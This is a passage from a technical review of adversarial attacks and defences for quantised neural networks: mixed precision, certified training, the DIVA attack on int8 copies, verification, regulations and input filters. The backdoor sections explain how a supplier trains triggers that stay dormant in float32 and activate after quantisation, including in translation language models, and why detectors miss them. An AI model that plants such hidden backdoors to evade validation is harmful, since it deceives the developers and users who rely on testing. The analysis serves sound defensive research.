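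The procedure tries evenly spaced levels and logarithmic ones, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. Logarithmic levels crowd together near zero, where most weights lie. With even levels at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0, but with levels at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 it becomes 0.125. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Weights | No attack | PGD, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% |
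| 3-bit, even levels | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| 3-bit, logarithmic levels | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| 2 to 4 bits, chosen by layer | 81.8% | 48.6% |

The chosen network used 4 bits in the first two layers and the last, 2 bits in nine others, and 3 bits in the remaining 20. The average was only 2.8 bits per layer, so the recovery came from assigning bits to the right layers. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because the activations stayed in floating point and the white-box attack did more damage than the gray-box one, which left accuracy at 75.7%.

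Song and colleagues chose the limits by trial and offer no proof that they suit other networks. The method also needs hardware that supports 2- to 4-bit weights with logarithmic levels. Google's microcontroller software supports 8 and 16 bits. Simple conversion already preserves robustness at those precisions, so there is little need for the method on an ordinary microcontroller.

Another approach from the same period was Lin and colleagues' penalty, which was meant to keep each layer from amplifying differences. When Song and colleagues tried it in 2020, they got worse results than Lin and colleagues had reported, and the computation needed for training became excessive for deep, wide networks.

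### Does small size limit robustness?

A network needs a more complicated decision boundary to give the same answer everywhere inside a box around each image than to classify only the images themselves correctly. This may be why Mądry and colleagues, and later Rodriguez and colleagues with retinal scans, found that larger networks did better after adversarial training. Both groups tested full-precision networks, most of them too large for a microcontroller.

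In Costa and Pinto's small networks, the accuracy lost to adversarial training varied widely. At int8, PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.7 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 12.5 for person detection and 1.0 for coffee plants. The person detector's error rate more than doubled, from 9.0% to 21.5%, which few manufacturers would accept. The person detector and the coffee network share the same basic design, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Distinguishing four conditions of a coffee plant may be easier than spotting a person anywhere in a photograph.

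A comparison of two of the CIFAR-10 networks suggests that a smaller network loses accuracy on unaltered pictures before it loses accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-20, which in its standard form has only about 270,000 weights, kept 46% to 48% accuracy under PGD and scored about 76% on unaltered pictures. Song and colleagues' wide ResNet kept 46.8% under PGD in the 2021 tests and scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. The small network matched the large one under attack but was about 11 points worse on unaltered pictures. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained and attacked their networks separately. It also conflicts with Rodriguez and colleagues' results on retinal scans, where the small network lost accuracy under attack as well.

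A developer can limit the loss of accuracy by training the network against smaller perturbations. Costa and Pinto trained a person detector to withstand changes of two brightness steps, a quarter of the standard eight, and it still lost 12.5 points. Training a small network to withstand all eight steps would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Adversarial training searches for bad perturbations. Jacobian regularisation instead tries to make the network's scores change slowly in every direction. The Jacobian J of a network is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which one class score changes as one pixel changes. The method adds the squares of all these slopes to the loss:

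total loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σₖ Σ_d (∂zₖ/∂x_d)²

Here zₖ is the score of class k, x_d is the d-th input value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The double sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F². A small perturbation δ changes the scores by about J·δ, whose length is at most ‖J‖_F · ‖δ‖₂. ‖J‖_F therefore works like a Lipschitz constant near the input image, and halving it roughly doubles the L2 change the network should withstand.

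Like adversarial training, the penalty adds work only during training, when it requires one gradient per class for each picture. But it controls the slopes only at the training pictures, so the scores may still change steeply a short distance away.

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, claim that a small network can get this protection without added overhead. They used QKeras, Google's library for quantisation-aware training, to build a network of about a million weights, each limited to three values. The weights occupy a calculated 410 kilobytes, compared with about 4.5 megabytes in floating point. During training, the software at first rounds only some of the weights, favouring those with a small rounding error, and then gradually rounds the rest.

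Ayaz and colleagues present as a theorem that QKeras introduces Jacobian regularisation layer by layer. In the proof, they observe that training passes each layer's Jacobian backwards through the network. But this happens in every network trained by backpropagation, including the full-precision one they describe as unprotected. Computing a Jacobian does not penalise its size, and the only loss they list is ordinary cross-entropy. The proof establishes that smaller Jacobians make a network less sensitive, but not that QKeras makes them smaller.

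They compared the three-valued network with undefended benchmark networks from MLPerf Tiny:

| Task | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Benchmark | 85.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-valued | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Spoken words | Benchmark | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Spoken words | Three-valued | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

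The attacks were too weak or too faulty to support a claim of robustness. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.6 in the L1 norm, which sums the changes to all pixels. The CIFAR-10 images were greyscale, with 1,024 pixels, so the average change was at most 0.0006 per pixel, less than a sixth of a brightness step. The standard budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a total change of 32, more than 50 times as much.

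Square Attack had the opposite problem. Its stated budget was 0.6 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. The network would give all these identical pictures the same label and be right about one time in ten. A proper attack at that budget must therefore leave accuracy at about 10% or less, but Square Attack left it at 73.6%. Either the attack failed badly or the actual budget was smaller than stated.

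In a further test using PGD with budgets up to 32/255, the three-valued network did better than QUANOS, an earlier method that sets each layer's precision by its sensitivity to adversarial noise. But PGD took only seven steps of 2/255, so without a random start it could move a pixel by at most 14/255, less than half the largest budget.

The full-precision result is also odd, because that version classified only 52.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 28 percentage points fewer than the three-valued version. A floating-point network can store the same three values exactly, so it can do anything the three-valued network can. The gap must come from poor training of the full-precision version, which makes it a bad baseline for judging what quantisation adds.

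Ayaz and colleagues did not rule out gradient masking. A transfer attack from a well-trained floating-point copy would be a simple check, and PGD with straight-through gradients and many more steps would be a better one. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) continues this work with QKeras, three-valued weights and the same layer-by-layer Jacobian argument. It reports better average results than QUANOS under white-box attacks, and better average results than the undefended speech benchmark under black-box attacks. An undefended network is easy to beat, so the useful comparison would be with an adversarially trained network of the same size under the same attacks.

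### Training for a guarantee

The accuracies under attack above are all upper bounds. Certified training is meant to provide a lower bound, a share of images on which no perturbation within the budget can succeed.

The simplest version replaces each pixel with the interval of values that the attacker could give it, then calculates the interval of possible outputs layer by layer. For example, a score might be twice the first input minus the second, with inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 that can each change by 0.03. The score is 0.7 and can change by at most 2 · 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.09, so it is always at least 0.61. If the rival class cannot score more than 0.5, no attack within the budget can change the label. Training then minimises the loss for the worst scores in these intervals, whereas adversarial training uses the worst image that PGD found.

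The intervals assume that every value is at its worst at the same time, even though this may not happen for any single image, so they grow too wide as they pass through the layers. To keep them narrow, training must keep the network's sensitivity low everywhere, which usually reduces ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training does. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly and for which that label is guaranteed.

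A robustness guarantee for the float32 weights does not cover the rounded ones. A developer can repeat the calculation with the int8 weights and the device's own rounding rules, which takes little more computation than classifying each picture a few times. If too many guarantees fail, the training can account for rounding by widening each weight into an interval of half a quantisation step on either side. These intervals are narrow at 8 bits, but at 3 bits they would be wide enough to make the guarantee much harder to keep.

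## When the tested model is not the one that ships

Developers often test a network in float32 and then ship an int8 conversion of it. The float32 test results, and even a mathematical proof of robustness, may not apply to the int8 version. Average accuracy usually changes little, but the two versions disagree on some pictures, and an attacker can create more such pictures. An attacker who supplies the network can also train it to misbehave only after conversion.

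### Fooling only the quantised copy

Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, used quantisation-aware training to prepare int8 versions of three ImageNet networks. The int8 versions were only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but one version was right and the other wrong on 6.3% to 8.1% of pictures, depending on the network. The int8 ResNet50, for example, got 1,510 pictures wrong that the original got right, and 925 right that the original got wrong.

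Their attack, called DIVA, looks for a perturbation that drives the two versions further apart:

maximise p_float(y | x + δ) − c · p_int8(y | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p_float and p_int8 are the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct label y. Raising p_float keeps the original network right, and lowering p_int8 makes the int8 network wrong. The constant c sets the balance between these aims and is normally 1.

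In one example, both versions correctly classified an image of a pineapple, with probabilities of 100.0% and 98.5%. After the attack, the original still assigned 76.1% to "pineapple", but the int8 version assigned 79.2% to "cairn", a pile of stones. That left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the difference between the versions grew from 1.5 to at least 55 percentage points.

The researchers tested 3,000 pictures that both versions classified correctly, using 20 steps at ε = 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the int8 version was wrong and the original was still right:

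| Attack | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | The int8 network | 30.2% to 50.9% |
| DIVA | Both networks | 92.3% to 97% |
| DIVA | The int8 network and an imitation of the original | 71.1% to 96.2% |
| DIVA | Imitations of both | 30.3% to 77.2% |

PGD did worse by this measure because it usually fooled the original as well. When only the int8 network had to be fooled, PGD did slightly better, succeeding 98.4% to 98.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% to 97.0% for DIVA. PGD's gradients came from the simulated rounding used in training, so these results also provide the direct test missing from the two microcontroller studies. Under this attack, the int8 networks correctly classified less than 2% of the pictures they had previously got right.

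DIVA also worked on a fully converted network. Hao and colleagues trained a face recogniser on photographs of 150 people, converted it for a phone-type processor and attacked it with gradients from the simulated version. The original was 99.4% accurate and the converted int8 version 99.0%, yet the attack succeeded on 98% of the test pictures. In one case, the int8 version identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognised Cage.

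An attack like this could mislead whoever investigates a fault. Hao and colleagues point out that a company may maintain thousands of converted versions of a network for different devices and use only the original for validation and debugging. If a customer reports a misread picture, an engineer who runs it through the original will get the right answer and may conclude that the network is fine. Running the picture through the customer's version as well would expose the attack, because every successful DIVA picture makes the two versions disagree. Unaltered pictures also cause disagreements, too often for a device to reject every such picture automatically, but the comparison would be useful for reviewing complaints.

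The success rates may be lower for networks that a developer simply converts. Hao and colleagues noticed that more than two epochs of quantisation-aware training made the versions disagree more. Simple conversion barely changed the gradients in *AERIAL*, so an attacker probably has less to exploit.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap but did not make the int8 network safe. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, DIVA succeeded 12.8% of the time with c = 5 and apparently about 21% with the best value of c, compared with 10.5% for PGD. But the int8 version was only about 22% accurate under either attack. DIVA's success rate was low largely because the original model was usually wrong too.

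### Backdoors that conversion switches on

An attacker who uses an adversarial example alters only the input, exploiting a weakness the network acquired by accident. A backdoor is a weakness that somebody deliberately trained into the network. The network behaves normally until a picture contains a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, and then gives the label the attacker chose. The same trigger works on nearly all pictures, so the attacker does not need to compute anything for a new one.

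Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained backdoors that stay dormant in float32 and become active when somebody quantises the network. The attacker is a supplier who publishes a pre-trained network for others to download and convert. The training loss is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ_b [ α · L(θ, x_T, y) + β · L(Q_b(θ), x_T, t) ]

Here x_T is a picture with the trigger, t is the attacker's label, and Q_b(θ) is the weights rounded to b bits. The first term trains the network on its ordinary task. The α term trains the float32 version to classify x_T as if the trigger were absent, and the β term trains the rounded versions to output t for x_T. The constants λ, α and β set the relative importance of the terms.

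Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight very little, but the attacker knows in advance how each weight will round. A related method in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism more clearly. If the rounding step is 0.01, weights of 0.026 and 0.034 both become 0.03. An attacker can therefore train a network with an active backdoor, work out the range of values that round to each stored integer, and retrain the float32 weights within those ranges until the backdoor disappears. Quantising the network then rounds every weight to the same integer as before, so the backdoor returns.

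Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, repeated the experiment of Hong and colleagues, running each test five times. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger that received the attacker's label:

| Network | Study | float32 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Hong and colleagues | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | Evans and Tanner | 24.4% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
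| MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Evans and Tanner | 11.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG16 | Hong and colleagues | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| VGG16 | Evans and Tanner | 12.8% | 12.8% | 90.3% |

With ten classes, about 10% of the pictures belong to the attacker's class anyway, so a success rate near 10% means the trigger has no effect. On the ten-class data, both teams found that 8 bits were enough to activate the backdoor in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, while VGG16 needed 4 bits. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, Hong and colleagues activated VGG16's backdoor at 8 bits with 99.4% success. Evans and Tanner averaged 73.4%, with very large differences between runs.

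Testing the int8 network's ordinary accuracy would not reveal the backdoor. On pictures without the trigger, the replication's ResNet18 was 92.6% accurate in float32 and 92.3% at 8 bits. Such a test would catch cruder sabotage. Hong and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 that was 93.2% accurate in float32 but 10.0% accurate at 8 bits, no better than guessing. In another version, quantisation cut accuracy on one class from 98.9% to zero, while accuracy on the rest was still 92.4%. A medical classifier sabotaged this way could miss every case of one disease, and a developer who tested only the float32 version would not notice.

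Retraining the whole network on a small set of clean pictures removed the backdoor, cutting its success at 8 bits to 11.0%. Adding random noise to the weights barely weakened it. Retraining only the last layer for a new task left a network that still put 70% of pictures with the trigger into a single class, though not the one the attacker had chosen. A hospital team that converts a downloaded network unchanged would therefore activate such a backdoor, but one that first retrains every layer on its own images would probably remove it by accident.

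Evans and Tanner also offer a way to calculate when a change in the weights is too small to activate a backdoor. A prediction cannot change if

margin > √2 · K · ‖Δθ‖₂

This is the Lipschitz guarantee for small changes to a picture, applied to the weights instead. Δθ is the change in the weights and K is the Lipschitz constant. They tried this on one picture and a ResNet18 whose backdoor appeared after pruning, which sets small weights to zero. The formula ruled out backdoor activation when they removed up to 10% of the weights, and the label changed at 17%. However, they estimated K only near the original weights, so the result is not a strict guarantee. The calculation also needs a picture with the trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

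The same problem affects language models. Dardini and colleagues trained translation models with a backdoor that caused no measured confusion of friend and foe before quantisation, but caused it in up to 85.02% of cases afterwards. The test messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits, so testing a model with one converter does not show that it is safe with another.

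### Did conversion to 8 bits defeat the backdoor detectors?

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor detectors on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The backdoors were ordinary ones, active at every precision. After the networks were converted to int8, none of the detectors found the backdoors, although the trigger still worked 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on traffic signs.

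Four of the five detectors had already missed both backdoors in float32, so conversion defeated only the fifth, Neural Cleanse. Pandey and Ye used standard settings and suggest that better tuning might have helped.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the network put every picture in that class. An unusually small patch for one class indicates a backdoor. On the float32 CIFAR-10 network, the patch for the backdoor's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the int8 network, every class had a patch of exactly 27.9, so patch size could not identify the backdoor's class.

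Pandey and Ye blame the way rounding distorts the loss, but a software limitation is a likelier cause. As in the malaria study, they used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which converts only linear layers. ResNet-18 has just one linear layer, at the end, so nearly all of their "int8" network was still in float32. But PyTorch does not pass gradients back through a quantised layer, even if it is the only one. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that is both effective and small. Without a gradient from the network, the search can only make the patch smaller, which would give the same patch size for every class.

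Their 4-bit test supports this explanation. They simulated the rounding of the weights but computed in floating point, so gradients were available. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, despite the much coarser rounding. It failed on CIFAR-10, where rounding to 4 bits had reduced the network's ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before conversion. This makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but it would miss Hong and colleagues' backdoors, which are dormant at that stage. A developer could instead check both the float32 network and a simulated int8 copy with straight-through gradients. Neither study tried that combination, and it might still fail, since Hong and colleagues found that Activation Clustering, one of the five detectors, did not catch their backdoors.

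### Proofs about the wrong network

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label a network assigns. Most verification tools treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that the resulting conclusions can be false for the quantised network.

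Rounding a single number can change a network's output. The value 5/16, or 0.3125, becomes 0.375 when rounded to three binary places, 0.25 with two and 0.5 with one. Suppose that a network chooses class A whenever this value is above 0.3. It chooses A at full precision, with three places and with one place, but not with two. Proving that the label is A at full precision, or checking the versions with one and three places, therefore does not guarantee that the two-place version will choose A.

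Testing the real-valued network can lead to false conclusions about the quantised one. Either network may be robust while the other is vulnerable, or both may be vulnerable but to different images. Giacobbe and colleagues found such errors on a digit classifier, and the errors became more common as the number of bits fell. A gradient descent search on the quantised network also missed some attacks.

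They solved this by verifying the integer network itself. They translated every multiplication, shift and clipping operation into logical constraints on bits, then added the constraint that the picture lies within the attack budget and receives the wrong label. A general-purpose solver either finds a picture that satisfies all the constraints, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists. By contrast, when the interval calculation used in certified training fails to prove robustness, an attack may or may not exist.

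This precision takes a lot of computing time. The classifier had only 890 neurons, yet at 6 to 10 bits the solver took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find an attack. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, made such searches up to about a thousand times faster. They worked out in advance which values could not vary, gave each variable only as many bits as it needed, and removed duplicated calculations. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming instead. Henzinger and colleagues noted that even the largest networks verified with real-number methods were tiny compared with those used to classify images and detect objects.

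It is less clear that quantised networks are fundamentally harder to verify. Henzinger and colleagues argued that they are, having proved that verifying them is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying real-valued networks is NP-complete. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder, though nobody has a fast general method for either. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, reply that the extra difficulty comes from the richer language in which the earlier paper stated the properties to be proved. They show that verification is NP-complete for quantised networks with a fixed precision, even with that language. The earlier proof relied on numbers whose length could grow enormously, so it does not apply to a network that always uses 8 bits. The practical obstacles are therefore network size and tool efficiency,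 and a developer with a very small int8 network can already verify the version that ships.

### What the rules require

The main EU, US and UN rules for medical devices and vehicles do not specifically require repeating robustness tests after quantisation. Several do require tests of the finished product, which should include the version of the network it runs.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing adversarial examples directly. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their security measures must deal with adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which would include the backdoors described above. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, a minimum robust accuracy or a list of attacks.

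These duties apply to the AI system that a company puts on the market, and Article 9 requires the company to test that system first. If the system contains an int8 network, tests of the float32 original alone would be weak evidence of compliance. A later switch to int8 would need a new conformity assessment if it counted as a "substantial modification". A change that leaves the product's purpose the same counts as one if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. The rule does not mention rounding, but it gives the company a reason to test the converted network, since the company can hardly know otherwise whether the conversion affects robustness.

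The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Under the original Act, medical devices belong to this second group if they need approval from an outside body.

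Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars. It lists vehicle-approval law separately, and Article 15 does not apply directly to products under that law. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Annex III does cover AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, so the same int8 sign reader could fall under Article 15 in a roadside traffic-control system but not in a car.

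The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends threat modelling and security testing in its cybersecurity guidance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion (inputs crafted to cause a wrong answer) among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have trouble getting a device cleared.

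A more general FDA rule probably matters more for quantisation. Since February 2026, the agency's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative products. A float32 network on a server does not represent an int8 network on a handheld scanner well. For a device already on sale, the manufacturer must generally seek new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid a separate application by getting advance approval for a plan that describes the change and how it will test the result. Such a plan could cover conversion to int8 and include attacks on the converted network among the tests.

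UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their security measures before a new type of vehicle gets approval. The EU and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker that changes how a camera reads a sign arguably fits that description, although the regulation does not mention neural networks or adversarial examples.

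Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. As with the AI Act, someone must first recognise that quantisation might be such a change. Vehicles already run networks at low precision, and Henzinger and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0 as an example of a computer designed for 8-bit networks. Because the regulation leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and the authority, a car could probably gain approval without anyone having attacked the int8 network it runs.

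## Feature squeezing, JPEG and other simple input filters

A developer who cannot retrain a network, or who has only its int8 file, can filter each image before it enters the network. Simple filters need few operations per pixel and can restore most of the accuracy lost to an attack. But the best results come from tests in which the attacker designed the images to fool the network without the filter. An attacker who takes the filter into account can usually get past it.

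### How the filters work

Feature squeezing combines two steps. The first reduces the number of colour levels. With b bits per colour, a value x between 0 and 255 becomes

x′ = round( x · (2ᵇ − 1)/255 ) · 255/(2ᵇ − 1)

Reducing 8-bit pixel values to 4 bits leaves 16 levels that are 17 brightness steps apart, so most one-step changes disappear and a few grow to 17 steps. A microcontroller can store the result for each of the 256 input values in a table, so the filter takes one lookup per value.

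The second step smooths the picture, usually by replacing each value with the median of a small window around it. This removes isolated changes but not broad ones. Suppose a 3-by-3 window contains eight values between 98 and 102 and one altered value of 140. The median is about 100, so the altered value disappears. But if the attacker brightens all nine values by two steps, the median also rises by two steps.

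Feature squeezing can also detect adversarial pictures. The device runs the network twice, once on the original picture and once on the squeezed one, and rejects the picture if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.

JPEG compression works on patterns instead of single pixels:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halve the resolution of the colour channels.
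2. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform one to a fine checkerboard.
4. Divide each weight by an entry in a table, round the result, and multiply it by the same entry. The entries are generally larger for finer patterns.
5. Reverse the earlier steps to get a picture back.

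To save a file, the software must also pack the rounded numbers tightly, but this loses no information and a filter can skip it.

At quality 50, JPEG's standard brightness table has an entry of 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest one. A checkerboard of pixels alternately two steps brighter and two steps darker adds about 13 to the finest pattern's weight. In a smooth part of the picture, this rounds to 0, so the checkerboard disappears. Brightening the whole block by two steps adds exactly 16 to the uniform pattern's weight, so that change is fully preserved.

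A plain version of the transform takes 16 multiplications per value to apply and another 16 to invert, and faster versions take far fewer. For a CIFAR-10 image, the plain version takes about 98,000 multiplications in total, less than 1% of the roughly 12.5 million in the MLPerf Tiny network. The filter needs to hold only eight rows of the image in memory at a time, about 2.3 kilobytes for a 96-by-96 colour image.

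Smoothing and JPEG compression can't be expected to remove a sticker or a road patch, because these are much larger than a smoothing window or a JPEG block. Sato and colleagues found that filters weakened their road patches only at settings that also disrupted normal lane keeping.

### Feature squeezing on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto put feature squeezing in front of their three small networks and tested them on the images that had fooled the unprotected versions. They left out the Boundary Attack and GeoDA for person detection because neither attack had worked on that task. The table gives the accuracy of the int8 networks.

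| Attack | CIFAR-10: no filter | Squeezed | Person: no filter | Squeezed | Coffee: no filter | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 83.0% | 91.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 81.1% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 40.6% | 63.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner-L∞ | 5.6% | 71.4% | 3.3% | 93.7% | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 70.6% | 2.2% | 95.3% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| Square-L∞ | 82.3% | 80.4% | 86.0% | 95.8% | 78.7% | 82.4% |
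| Boundary Attack | 6.5% | 82.5% | – | – | 1.0% | 75.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 75.0% | – | – | 4.5% | 50.0% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.5 points. The float32 and int16 networks gave almost the same results, so the filter's benefit does not depend on low precision. Under nearly every attack, squeezing also did better than Pixel Defend, a neural denoiser too large for a microcontroller.

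The person-detection figures look wrong. Without an attack, the filter raised int8 accuracy from 91.0% to 96.6%, and float32 accuracy from 91.3% to 97.0%. Smoothing discards information, so it should not remove more than half of a network's errors. Even under AutoAttack, the filtered network scored higher than the unfiltered one did without an attack. Costa and Pinto may have tested the filter on an easier set of images, as they seem to have done with their adversarially trained person detector, or on a different copy of the network. The filter probably helped, because accuracy under AutoAttack rose so much, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

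### Why squeezing failed on coffee plants

Feature squeezing raised accuracy under AutoAttack on coffee plant images only from 9.5% to 14.4%. Costa and Pinto attribute the small gain to the size of the images. They argue that a larger image has more altered pixels, so most of a pixel's neighbours are altered too and smoothing cannot recover the original value.

Their own measurements do not support this. Smoothing uses only a small window of values at a time, so its effect depends on the share of values altered rather than the total. AutoAttack altered about 99% of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, where the filter worked well, and about 91% in a coffee picture. The second figure assumes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that best fits the counts of altered values.

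AutoAttack was stronger on coffee plants, where its budget was 0.009, compared with 0.004 on the other two tasks. It changed coffee pictures by about two brightness steps per value on average, compared with 0.8 for CIFAR-10. The stronger attack is only part of the explanation, because Carlini–Wagner-L∞ made changes of similar size on both tasks (1.3 steps for coffee and 1.1 for CIFAR-10), and squeezing still left the coffee network with only 15.2% accuracy.

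The filter was also much weaker on coffee plants. Costa and Pinto list these settings:

| Task | Colour depth | Smoothing window | Window as share of picture width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 2 pixels | 6% |
| Person detection | 8 bits | 6 pixels | 6% |
| Coffee plants | 8 bits | 2 pixels | 1% |

Ordinary images already have 8 bits per colour channel, so the coffee network had almost no protection apart from a tiny smoothing window. The filter lowered accuracy on unaltered coffee images by only 0.1 points, which suggests there was room for a stronger one.

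This filter may have been so mild because of how Costa and Pinto chose the settings. For each task, they kept the settings that worked best against PGD, but the PGD budgets they list are at most a fifth of a brightness step. Rounding to 8 bits removes most changes that small, so a stronger filter would have looked unnecessary.

The Boundary Attack changed coffee pictures far more than AutoAttack did, by about 14 brightness steps per value, yet squeezing raised accuracy from 1.0% to 75.5%. Costa and Pinto attribute this recovery to the reduction in colour levels, which cannot be right if the colour depth stayed at 8 bits. Smoothing is a likelier explanation. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise and gradually reduces it, so the remaining noise probably still varies from pixel to pixel, and smoothing removes that kind of noise well.

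### What squeezing costs on a microcontroller

Costa and Pinto consider feature squeezing feasible on Arm Cortex-M chips that have signal-processing instructions or a floating-point unit. They suggest combining it with adversarial training, which they expect to add "probably insignificant overhead". This estimate is a judgement, not a measurement of time or energy.

Filtering with a small window appears to add little computation. Sorting the four values in a 2-by-2 window takes five comparisons, or about 15,000 for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 12.5 million multiplications in the network.

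The 6-by-6 window used for person detection, however, holds 36 values, and sorting them takes about 140 comparisons, or 3.9 million for a 96-by-96 colour picture. The benchmark's person detector needs only about 7.5 million multiplications, so a careless implementation of the filter could increase the number of operations by half. A better implementation keeps a running count of the values in the window. Each time the window moves by one pixel, it removes six old values and adds six new ones, which takes less than a tenth of the computation.

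These counts don't include the effect of hardware. Signal-processing instructions can perform several multiplications at once but may not speed up sorting as much, so the filter's share of the running time could exceed its share of the operations.

### Attacks made without the filter

The main weakness of this experiment is that nobody attacked the filter. Costa and Pinto reused adversarial images they had computed against the unprotected networks. They explain that filters are known to cause gradient masking and so give a false sense of security. But that is a reason to attack the filter with a method that avoids masking, because leaving the filter out of the attack also gives a false sense of security.

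Some of the necessary attacks were already available. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the final label and need no gradient, so Costa and Pinto could have run both on the filter and the network as a single system.

Costa and Pinto's comparison of filters with adversarial training favours the filters, because they computed new attacks against each adversarially trained network but none against the filtered network. Under Carlini–Wagner-L∞, the int8 CIFAR-10 network kept 71.4% accuracy with squeezing but only 18.0% after PGD adversarial training. They conclude from this comparison that filters are more robust than training-based defences against small perturbations.

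### How an attacker gets past a filter

An attacker who runs PGD on a filtered network needs a gradient through the filter too. Colour reduction blocks that gradient, as rounding inside a network does, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye and colleagues used the real filter on the forward pass and replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass. This substitution suits colour reduction because the squeezed value stays close to the original. At 4 bits, the two differ by at most 8.5 brightness steps. The attacker measures the loss on the squeezed picture, so the search keeps only changes that survive squeezing. The attacker can also exploit the filter, because moving a value by one step across a rounding threshold changes the network's input by 17 steps.

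An attacker can backpropagate through median smoothing directly, because the median of a window is one of its values and the gradient passes to that pixel alone. Repeated PGD steps can then build up a perturbation broad enough to survive the smoothing.

For more complicated filters, an attacker can use a closer approximation, for example by replacing the rounding in JPEG with a smooth function. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), one team argued in 2017 that JPEG was a very effective defence, and another bypassed it entirely that year by making it differentiable. An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the filter and take gradients from that network.

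Räber and colleagues tried all three methods on ImageNet classifiers, with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind JPEG and several learned compressors, which are neural networks trained to compress pictures and restore them:

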